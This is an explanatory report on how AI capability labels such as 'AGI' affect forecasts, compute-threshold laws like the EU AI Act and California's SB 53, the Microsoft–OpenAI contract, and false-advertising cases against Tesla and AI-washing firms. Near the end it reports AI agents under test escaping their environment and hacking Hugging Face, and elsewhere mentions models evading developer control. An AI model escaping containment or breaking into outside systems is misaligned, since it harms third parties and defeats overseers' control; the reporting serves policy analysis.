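The researchers in the 2023 survey gave 27 years as the time to an even chance, so an early solution does not strictly prove them wrong. On the simplest kind of gamma curve, that forecast implies a chance of about 7% within the first three years. Their combined curve had a different shape, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but it was probably small. The miss is slightly worse under the survey's definition, which counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Feasibility may therefore have arrived before the proof did. The researchers also gave 22 years for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish today.

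The 2025 expert panel had far more evidence to draw on. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, surveyed between mid-August and mid-September 2025, gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI announced its proof about a year after the survey.

One problem solved in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year, or 9% from the survey to the end of 2027. A forecaster who expected mathematicians to continue at that pace, and assumed that AI would have some part in whatever they solved, would have given almost the same answer as the median expert, who said 10%. The experts as a group had added almost nothing for the speed at which AI was improving.

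The forecasters disagreed widely, though, and the panel's written explanations show why. Those who gave high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company, working with a team of mathematicians, was "close to solving" one of the problems (later identified as Navier–Stokes), in "a year or year and a half". High forecasters treated this as strong, concrete evidence, while low forecasters mostly did not mention it or dismissed companies' claims. One expert preferred the view of the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

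DeepMind's head was strictly wrong, because a different company found the proof, and it took 20 months rather than 18. But anyone who took his statement as a sign of how close the whole field was would have done much better than someone who ignored it. The Clay Institute's president was a worse guide, despite knowing the problems well and having no product to sell.

The high forecasters proved more accurate, but they had more to go on than DeepMind's statement. They also cited the gold medals that AI systems had just won at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the fact that a computer can check a proof. Low forecasters replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career, and some thought that language models would need an entirely new architecture. The forecasters' explanations don't show how much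 the DeepMind statement influenced anyone. People who already expected rapid progress may just have been more likely to quote it.

Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, and in the one earlier case it took more than seven. Several respondents concluded that a solution by 2027 or even 2030 was almost impossible whatever AI could do. They may have been right about the award, but forecasts that were low for this reason are not evidence of doubt about the technology. A reader who saw only the median could not have known whether the rules or doubts about AI had lowered it.

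Forecasts on Metaculus also depended on such conditions. The median in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was still December 2035 in June 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's announcement. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, and only 17 people had answered it. A simpler question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), had attracted 230 forecasters, who in November 2025 gave a 38% chance, also leaning the wrong way but only slightly.

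### When a label is evidence

A company's statement can be self-serving and still be informative. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often the company would make it if it were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this exact.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 companies each release an AI system, and that 20 of the systems can run an office's accounts without help. Before we know how a system is advertised, we should give it a 20% chance of having this ability. Companies advertise 18 of the 20 systems that have it (90%) as "autonomous agents", but they also use the label for 48 of the 80 that lack it (60%). Of the 66 labelled systems, 18 have the ability, so seeing the label should raise our estimate by only seven points, to 27%.

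Now suppose that companies are more careful and use the label for only 10% of the systems that lack the ability. Then 18 of the labeled systems have the ability and 8 don't, so the chance that a labeled system has it rises to 18/26, or 69%. The label is more informative to the buyer only because fewer systems that lack the ability carry it.

| Use of the label when the ability is absent (invented) | Chance of the ability, before hearing | With the label | Without the label |
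|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 27% | 6% |
| 10% | 20% | 69% | 3% |

The last column shows that even a badly misused label is informative when it is missing. If most companies call their product an autonomous agent whether or not it is one, a company that chooses not to has probably noticed a problem.

A listener who thinks a company would make the same claim whether or not it was true should discount the claim fully, which under this rule means leaving the estimate unchanged. Many sceptics go further and treat a boast as evidence that the product is bad, which makes sense only if companies boast more about bad products than about good ones.

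For example, a panelist might have started with a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and thought the head of DeepMind was three times as likely to make his statement if a solution was near as if it was not. (These numbers are also invented.) The statement should then have moved the panelist's odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. Dismissing the statement would have been correct only if it was no more likely when a solution was near than when one was not, and that is hard to believe of a promise with an 18-month deadline.

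### When discounting helps

Estimating how often a company uses a claim falsely is hard in practice. One clue is whether anyone can show that the claim is false. OpenAI deleted the 2025 post about GPT-5 and the ten open problems after a mathematician objected. Claims like that can be false, but a false one is embarrassing and does not last long. Nobody can disprove the announcement of an "AGI era", so a company can use the phrase without risking embarrassment, and a listener loses little accuracy by ignoring it.

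A specific claim is not necessarily reliable. Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis gave a number and a year, but his record of missed dates is a better guide to his next date than his confidence is. The same is true of any speaker with a long enough record. Most executives have no such record because they prefer vague phrases such as "could" and "coming into view".

Several executives who agree may provide little more evidence than one. If two companies independently used our badly abused label about the same technology, belief would rise from 20% to 27% and then to 36%. But if the second only copies the first, it should stay at 27%. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off", and all of them face that pressure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered a more innocent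 explanation: people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. Their optimism may be sincere, but a hundred employees who joined because they shared a belief provide less evidence for it than a hundred people who reached it independently.

Discounting a company's claims reduces accuracy most when the company knows something that outsiders can't. The model that solved Navier–Stokes was internal to OpenAI, so nobody outside the company could have tested it beforehand. Public benchmarks describe released systems, so they lag behind what the laboratories have, and a forecaster who waits for them will be late whenever progress is fast. Company statements are then some of the only evidence about unreleased systems, even though they come from the people with the most to gain. Companies have much less of an advantage when they make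 claims about customers, profits or millions of vehicles, because those outcomes depend on regulators, competitors and buyers whose plans they can't see either.

A ministry that gives a company's claim a 27% chance of being true should expect it to be false, but may still have good reason to prepare in case it is true. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Altman and Amodei may well be too optimistic about dates, but observes that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, people would put some time into planning for it.

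## Do labels set off legal duties or change what governments do?

Legislators have mostly tied extra legal duties to capability thresholds rather than to words such as "AGI". These thresholds are set levels of ability, or of a stand-in for ability such as the computing power used in training. Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived did not push any model over such a threshold, because it changed neither the computing power used to train a model nor its test results.

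### What triggers the duties in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". Regulators presume that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). A company can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also add a model below that figure, for instance because of its test results or number of users.

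"High-impact capabilities" sounds like a label and needs almost as much interpretation as one. The Act defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Read literally, this might exclude the second-best model in the world, and a model that qualified in 2024 could stop qualifying only because better ones had come out. Somebody also has to choose the tests for comparing models. With the 10²⁵ threshold, regulators can avoid most of these arguments, which is probably its main advantage.

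California's law, SB 53, sets a higher threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law defines a "frontier model" as one trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations, built for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A company that has trained such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as well as a report with each new frontier model.

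According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers dangers including expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and models that evade their developer's control. Under the statute, these are catastrophic risks only if they could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

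Both laws count more than the first, longest stage of training, but they describe the rest differently.

| Rule | Threshold | Computing power that counts | Exceptions and additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | All training meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the making of artificial training data | Companies can contest the presumption; the Commission can add models below it |
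| SB 53, frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | The original training, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The fullest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |

The difference could decide whether a law applies. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training, 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁵ for generating practice problems with another model. The EU rule counts all three, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, far above its threshold. California's definition does not mention generating training data. If the company leaves that step out, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ and the model does not qualify as a frontier model, but it does if regulators insist on counting the step. These figures are invented, but developers do use models to produce training data for other models.

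### Models at the frontier that are not "frontier models"

A compute threshold can miss the models it is meant to cover. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many had used considerably fewer. The models below 10²⁶ included some that had advanced the state of the art. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the other training that follows the first stage, so it covers nearly everything that SB 53 counts.

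A Claude model below the threshold is therefore not a "frontier model" under California law, even if it was the best in the world at something when it was released. The legal term now understates what these models can do, and anyone who uses it to identify the most capable systems will miss some of them.

The practical effect is smaller than it sounds, because Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, not all. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. Training even one such model makes Anthropic a frontier developer, which must publish a framework. The gap is in the duties attached to each model, such as the report that must accompany a release. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods would not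 have to publish them. If that company had never trained a model above the threshold, it would have no duties under the law at all.

Most of these models may still be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times lower. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised the opposite problem when he criticised a proposal for an American threshold at the same level. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher, and warned of costs for smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's post appeared four days after Sacks's remarks. Most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks could still be right about the burden on small companies, but the threshold is much closer to the leading models than he believed.

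His mistake was understandable, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a company has used. Regulators have much the same problem, so they depend on the company to report the figure that determines whether they may regulate it.

The right threshold also keeps changing as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as productive. If so, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train with the old methods takes only 10²⁶ with the new ones, and a law meant to cover models of that ability would have to lower its threshold by two-thirds. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because smaller models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest, but the law he signed a year later kept the threshold of 10²⁶.

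Alternatives to counting operations have gaps too. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, this measure would reflect the gains from a more efficient training method. But Kaplan points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

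Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill under which the government would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This is the most relevant trigger, because people care about expected harm. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to forecast the harm, and the company that knows most about the model will usually want to release it.

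### What triggers the duties in company frameworks

The largest developers also have their own safety frameworks, and SB 53 requires companies above its revenue threshold to publish one. These frameworks rely mainly on tests. Companies name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and decide what safeguards a model with those capabilities would need before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model's help, and evaluators measure how much more often those with help succeed.

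Whether a model crosses these thresholds doesn't depend on whether anyone calls it AGI. But the frameworks contain labels too. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. From October 2024 until February 2026, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. These descriptions are far more specific than "AGI", but two people looking at the same test results could disagree about whether a model met them.

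OpenAI faced such a dispute in February 2026, after it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that the company might have broken SB 53 by leaving them out. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that also had "long-range autonomy", which it believed this one lacked. The legal argument depended on whether the model deserved a capability label that OpenAI had written and applied itself, while wanting to sell the model.

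### The incentive to stay below a threshold

A developer may gain from impressing customers and from sounding modest to a regulator, so it can advertise its model as the most intelligent in the world while reporting that it falls just short of the level at which costly safeguards begin. OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 somewhat resembled this. Eleven days after Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a new complaint from the Midas Project. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on the danger of losing control of its models, and had not done so for the Astra releases. If this unproven accusation is correct, OpenAI talked freely about its model's power when this helped sales but published less about the dangers than it had promised.

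The temptation is greatest when test results are unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had done so well on most of the company's automated tests of research ability that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the entry-level-researcher threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They knew the work and the model better than any outsider, but they also worked for a company that wanted to release it. The forum writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next major model.

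Outside review can help, but reviewers depend on the company's cooperation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether its models might automate AI research. The reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. A reader who distrusts Anthropic can therefore check METR's reasoning but not much of the evidence.

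Companies have also clearly erred toward the higher label. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The companies may have been cautious, but they may also have wanted customers to hear that their products were powerful enough to be dangerous. These cases make it hard to argue that developers routinely understate their models' capabilities. Developers do have an incentive to understate them, but nobody has measured how often they act on it.

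A company could likewise stop training just short of a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to avoid paperwork. Kaplan's figures don't suggest that Anthropic did this. Using "considerably less" compute than the threshold saves money with or without a law, and a company using the threshold to escape attention would have had little reason to publish the figures.

SB 53 discourages frontier developers from understating catastrophic risk. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless they made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Under this rule, a developer takes more legal risk by saying "our model cannot help anyone build a weapon" than by saying "AGI has arrived".

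### When AGI was a term in a contract

The best-known case of an AI label with legal force was the use of "AGI" in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would have no right to what OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through seven years of public statements and press reports.

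| Date | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter: systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's licence to later technology |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate the maximum profits due to early investors, about $100 billion | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods until 2030 at the latest |
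| April 2026 | No test | Nothing; the licence and payments run to fixed dates |

The charter's definition was a poor basis for a contract. OpenAI said that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so one party could end the other's rights by interpreting a vague phrase. The profit test was easier to apply, but it measured earning power rather than capability. A mediocre product could have passed if everyone had to buy it, while a brilliant scientific system that earned little would have failed. The test also still required judgment, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits, not to have generated them already.

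Once the October 2025 agreement introduced an expert panel, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. The panel would still have needed a definition, and a joint statement in February 2026 said only that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. The October agreement also began to make the definition less important, because Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end after 2030 even if the panel never met.

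In April 2026 the companies dropped the condition. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the clause. The same deal let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, as The Decoder reported, so the companies could simply have traded the clause for other terms. They may also have dropped it partly because they had tried to define AGI and given up.

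OpenAI never invoked the clause, so nobody knows whether a court would have accepted the label. If Brockman had declared AGI in the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether he was invoking the clause. The clause has since been removed, so by September 2026 he could speak of an "AGI era" without affecting anyone's rights.

### A label that could become law

California may soon try something similar in public law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations the state published in November 2026 for strengthening SB 53. They include state baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap "recursive self-improvement".

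"Recursive self-improvement" would then have the same role as "AGI" had in the contract, and people already define it in different ways. The governor's office describes a model that can design its own successor without human input. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, describes AI that fully automates AI research and development. Suppose that AI systems at a company propose every experiment, write all the code and analyse all the results, while one manager approves each new model. This could well meet Carnegie's definition, but the company could argue that it doesn't meet the governor's because the manager's approval is human input. A cap would need an operational definition, which specifies the observations that would settle whether the term applies. Otherwise, companies could avoid the cap by having a person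 approve each model.

### AGI in official documents

Officials use "AGI" and "superintelligence" much more freely when they set priorities than when they write rules. The clearest example is the 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for AI in the Pentagon's supply chain.

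The commission described AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, and added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different goals, because a system could match ordinary people at everything and still perform worse than the best chess player or surgeon. A government that spent billions on the programme would need to know which goal it was pursuing, at least to decide when to stop.

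Talk of an AI race also depends on what the other side is trying to build. In April 2023 China's Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators can render this as "artificial general intelligence" or as "general-purpose AI", the EU's term for models like those behind today's chatbots. The first translation would suggest a national bid for machines that match people at everything, while the second would suggest support for a promising industry. It isn't clear from the Chinese phrase alone which the Politburo meant.

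Congress did not create the programme the commission had asked for. In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, whose founding order also invoked the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to give scientists a shared platform for using AI in research, not to acquire AGI. The annual defence law passed the following month dealt with AGI more directly. It required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of advanced AI, including AGI, which is a real consequence but a much smaller one than a Manhattan Project.

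In October 2026, Trump announced a government task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. We cannot tell from the name what the task force will do, and the name did not commit Trump to stricter rules. In November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

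None of this proves that the labels changed policy. Officials who already wanted to outspend China may have chosen "AGI" because it made their case sound urgent, and would have used another word without it. A better test would compare how often legislators funded similar proposals with and without the term, but no such study is known.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Many critics think such language affects policy by leading governments to neglect other problems. They argue that ministers who worry about superintelligence will pay less attention to biased hiring software, fraud or chatbots that harm children.

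*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this argument about researchers. One of the six traps it describes is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word believe they share a goal. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when a field postpones deciding what a system is for and whom it should serve, on the grounds that a general system will do everything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue more specific and more varied goals. Their argument about the illusion of consensus is persuasive, given how many definitions of AGI are in use, but it concerns how a field should choose its goals and doesn't measure how much work on present harms has been lost.

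Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, regards AGI as a myth that distorts and distracts governance. He thinks an all-powerful general machine is not a coherent thing to regulate, and that governments should make rules for particular uses of computing, where they can identify the harm and who is responsible. This advice is sound for many risks, since a rule for medical software needs to address medicine. It works less well for a model that can both tutor a child and break into a computer network, because nobody knows during training which use will matter. A government can also regulate such a model without believing in AGI, as the EU and California do.

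Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best test of the distraction claim, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

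This is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed supply of worry. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on hiring software. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so they don't measure the effect of years of coverage. And they tested stories about catastrophe, not the word "AGI", which companies more often use to promise benefits.

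The California governor's office lists state laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers, as well as on frontier models, so lawmakers there clearly did not have to choose only one kind of risk to address. But the office was praising its own work, and California has an unusually large and well-staffed legislature. We also can't tell from the list which laws on present harms might have passed if frontier models had taken up less time. Mueller and Blili-Hamelin's team may be right that attention is scarce where decisions are made, but they have not shown that AGI talk uses it up.

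Ziosi and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become "serious, documented concerns" a year later, because models had found unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. A government that had dismissed these risks as science fiction would have acted too late, as would one that had waited for agreement that AGI existed, which has still not been reached.

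### Preparing without agreeing on the word

Ziosi and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because regulating too early may entrench the wrong approach while regulating too late leaves people exposed. RAND's review of AGI forecasts found that experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, so policymakers can't simply plan for the most likely year.

A government that is unsure when dangerous models will arrive can still compare costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a reporting system costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage if such models arrive within five years. The system is worth paying for if the chance of that is more than 1%, so a forecaster who says 5% and another who says 50% should both support it, even though they disagree about whether AGI is near. They would disagree about a measure that prevents the same damage but costs $300 million,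 such as a long delay to useful products, because it is worth paying for only if the chance is above 30%. The uncertainty is therefore a good argument for low-cost measures that produce information, and a much weaker one for a Manhattan Project.

SB 53 is a light form of regulation. It lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to publish what they do, and is meant to give officials the evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have followed with laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

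In the first serious test of this approach, SB 53's reporting threshold was too high to capture the kind of early evidence the law was designed to collect. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet the threshold. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident when it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company normally causes neither.

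OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 but later asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The state's November recommendations would require companies to report more kinds of incident.

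## Have penalties for misleading labels worked?

California's SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but most capability labels make boastful claims about ordinary products. American regulators challenge those claims under older laws on deceptive advertising and securities fraud. The most thorough case about a product name also comes from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) spent nearly five years investigating and pursuing Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

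### What Tesla told buyers

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving both need a driver who watches the road throughout. Yet from May 2021 Tesla's website described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It said that owners would only need to get in and name a destination, and that the car would check their calendar if they said nothing. The website also stated that the features then available required active supervision. The California DMV responded that such a disclaimer contradicts the original claim and "does not cure the violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022).

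Accounts of the case disagree about when the DMV filed its accusations. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) gives November 2023, but a Los Angeles newspaper quoted them in August 2022. The official case title, which appears in Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, refers to a "First Amended Accusation", so the DMV filed the original accusations on July 28, 2022, and a revised version in November 2023.

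Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla claimed a constitutional right to free speech and argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. Tesla also argued that "capability", then part of the name "Full Self-Driving Capability", described what the cars might do in future. An administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

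### The judge's reasoning

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found both names misleading, for different reasons. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. The judge rejected Tesla's defence that no reasonable person would take the name literally. Under that defence, a company could have protected itself by exaggerating more. The judge also rejected the claim that Tesla was only describing its plans, because the marketing used the present tense.

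"Autopilot" was harder to judge, since an aircraft with an autopilot still needs a pilot. The judge did not find the word plainly false, but she found that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot did not need the driver's constant attention. She placed the word in a long tradition of deliberately ambiguous advertising, which misleads customers but leaves the seller "some level of deniability" about what the word meant. This is almost exactly what LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting.

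After the ruling, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward". The judge had already written in her decision that the DMV may act to prevent deceptive advertising without evidence that it has deceived or harmed anyone, as *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* reports. That rule is sensible, because a safety regulator should not have to wait for a crash. But it also means we can learn little from the ruling about how many buyers Tesla misled, although the judge did consider surveys of people who had seen the marketing. She declined to order compensation because the case had not established a measurable financial loss.

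### A suspension that never happened

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted her findings, but it permanently set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the licence to sell.

By then Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

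Tesla did not lose a day of sales, but the threat of a suspension was serious because the company had registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, or about 15,000 a month. The judge had written that Tesla had given the DMV no reason to expect it to change the name unless it faced a suspension.

Tesla sued that same month to overturn the finding. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV never showed that consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing warnings. No ruling on the suit is known.

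### Why customers find it harder to win

Buyers who want their money back face a stricter test than the DMV did. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed a group of Californians to sue Tesla together over its self-driving claims. The judge reasoned that Tesla has no independent dealers, so almost everyone who spends thousands of dollars on the software will have read about it on Tesla's website (*class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, 2025).

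A federal appeals court later ruled that the drivers could no longer sue as a group because it found no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. Without a group lawsuit, few people will hire a lawyer to recover the price of a software package.

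The largest award against Tesla came from a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. In August 2025 a Florida jury put the damages at $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible, as Tesla (2026) states in a quarterly report. With its share of those damages and another $200 million in punitive damages, Tesla would owe about $243 million. It has appealed. This was a product liability case, so the award was not a penalty for using the name "Autopilot".

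### Companies that overstated their AI

It is easier to punish a company for saying that it uses AI when it doesn't, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The commission's chair said they had told clients "they were using AI in certain ways when, in fact, they were not" (SEC (2024)). Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024) summarises the allegations that neither had developed the AI it promised. FinanceFeeds' *SEC sues Delphia and Global Predictions out of $400,000 for "AI washing"* reports that Delphia made false statements in official filings and on its website for about four years.

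The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, brought similar cases against companies that had working software but exaggerated what it could do. The table lists some of the two agencies' best-known actions.

| Company | Claim | What the agency said was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies would do well | It had not built this AI | $225,000 |
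| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false, and it had not built the AI it promised | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | Its chatbot was a "robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's | $193,000 |
| accessiBe (FTC, 2025) | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | The tool often failed to do so | $1 million |
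| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Independent tests on general text found 53% | No payment; it must have evidence for future claims |
| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | No fine |
| Nate (SEC and Justice Department, 2025) | Its shopping app used AI to complete purchases | Contractors completed them by hand | Fraud charges against its founder |

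In the Presto and Nate cases, investors believed that software was doing work that people were actually doing. Nate is the only case in the table with criminal charges, which are accusations and not findings. Prosecutors said that the founder raised more than $40 million by overstating an automation rate that was close to zero.

Workado's claim was the easiest to check because it included a number. A detector that is right 53% of the time is barely better than a coin toss if half the texts are AI-written. The company had developed its detector on academic writing but sold it for all kinds of text, so it also treated success on one kind of task as a general ability.

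### "Agent washing"

The research firm Gartner uses "agent washing" for a similar practice, in which sellers rename ordinary software as AI agents. In June 2025 it predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls (BizTechReports' *Gartner Predicts Over 40% of Agentic AI Projects Will Be Canceled* (2025)). In the same announcement, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell AI agents were genuine.

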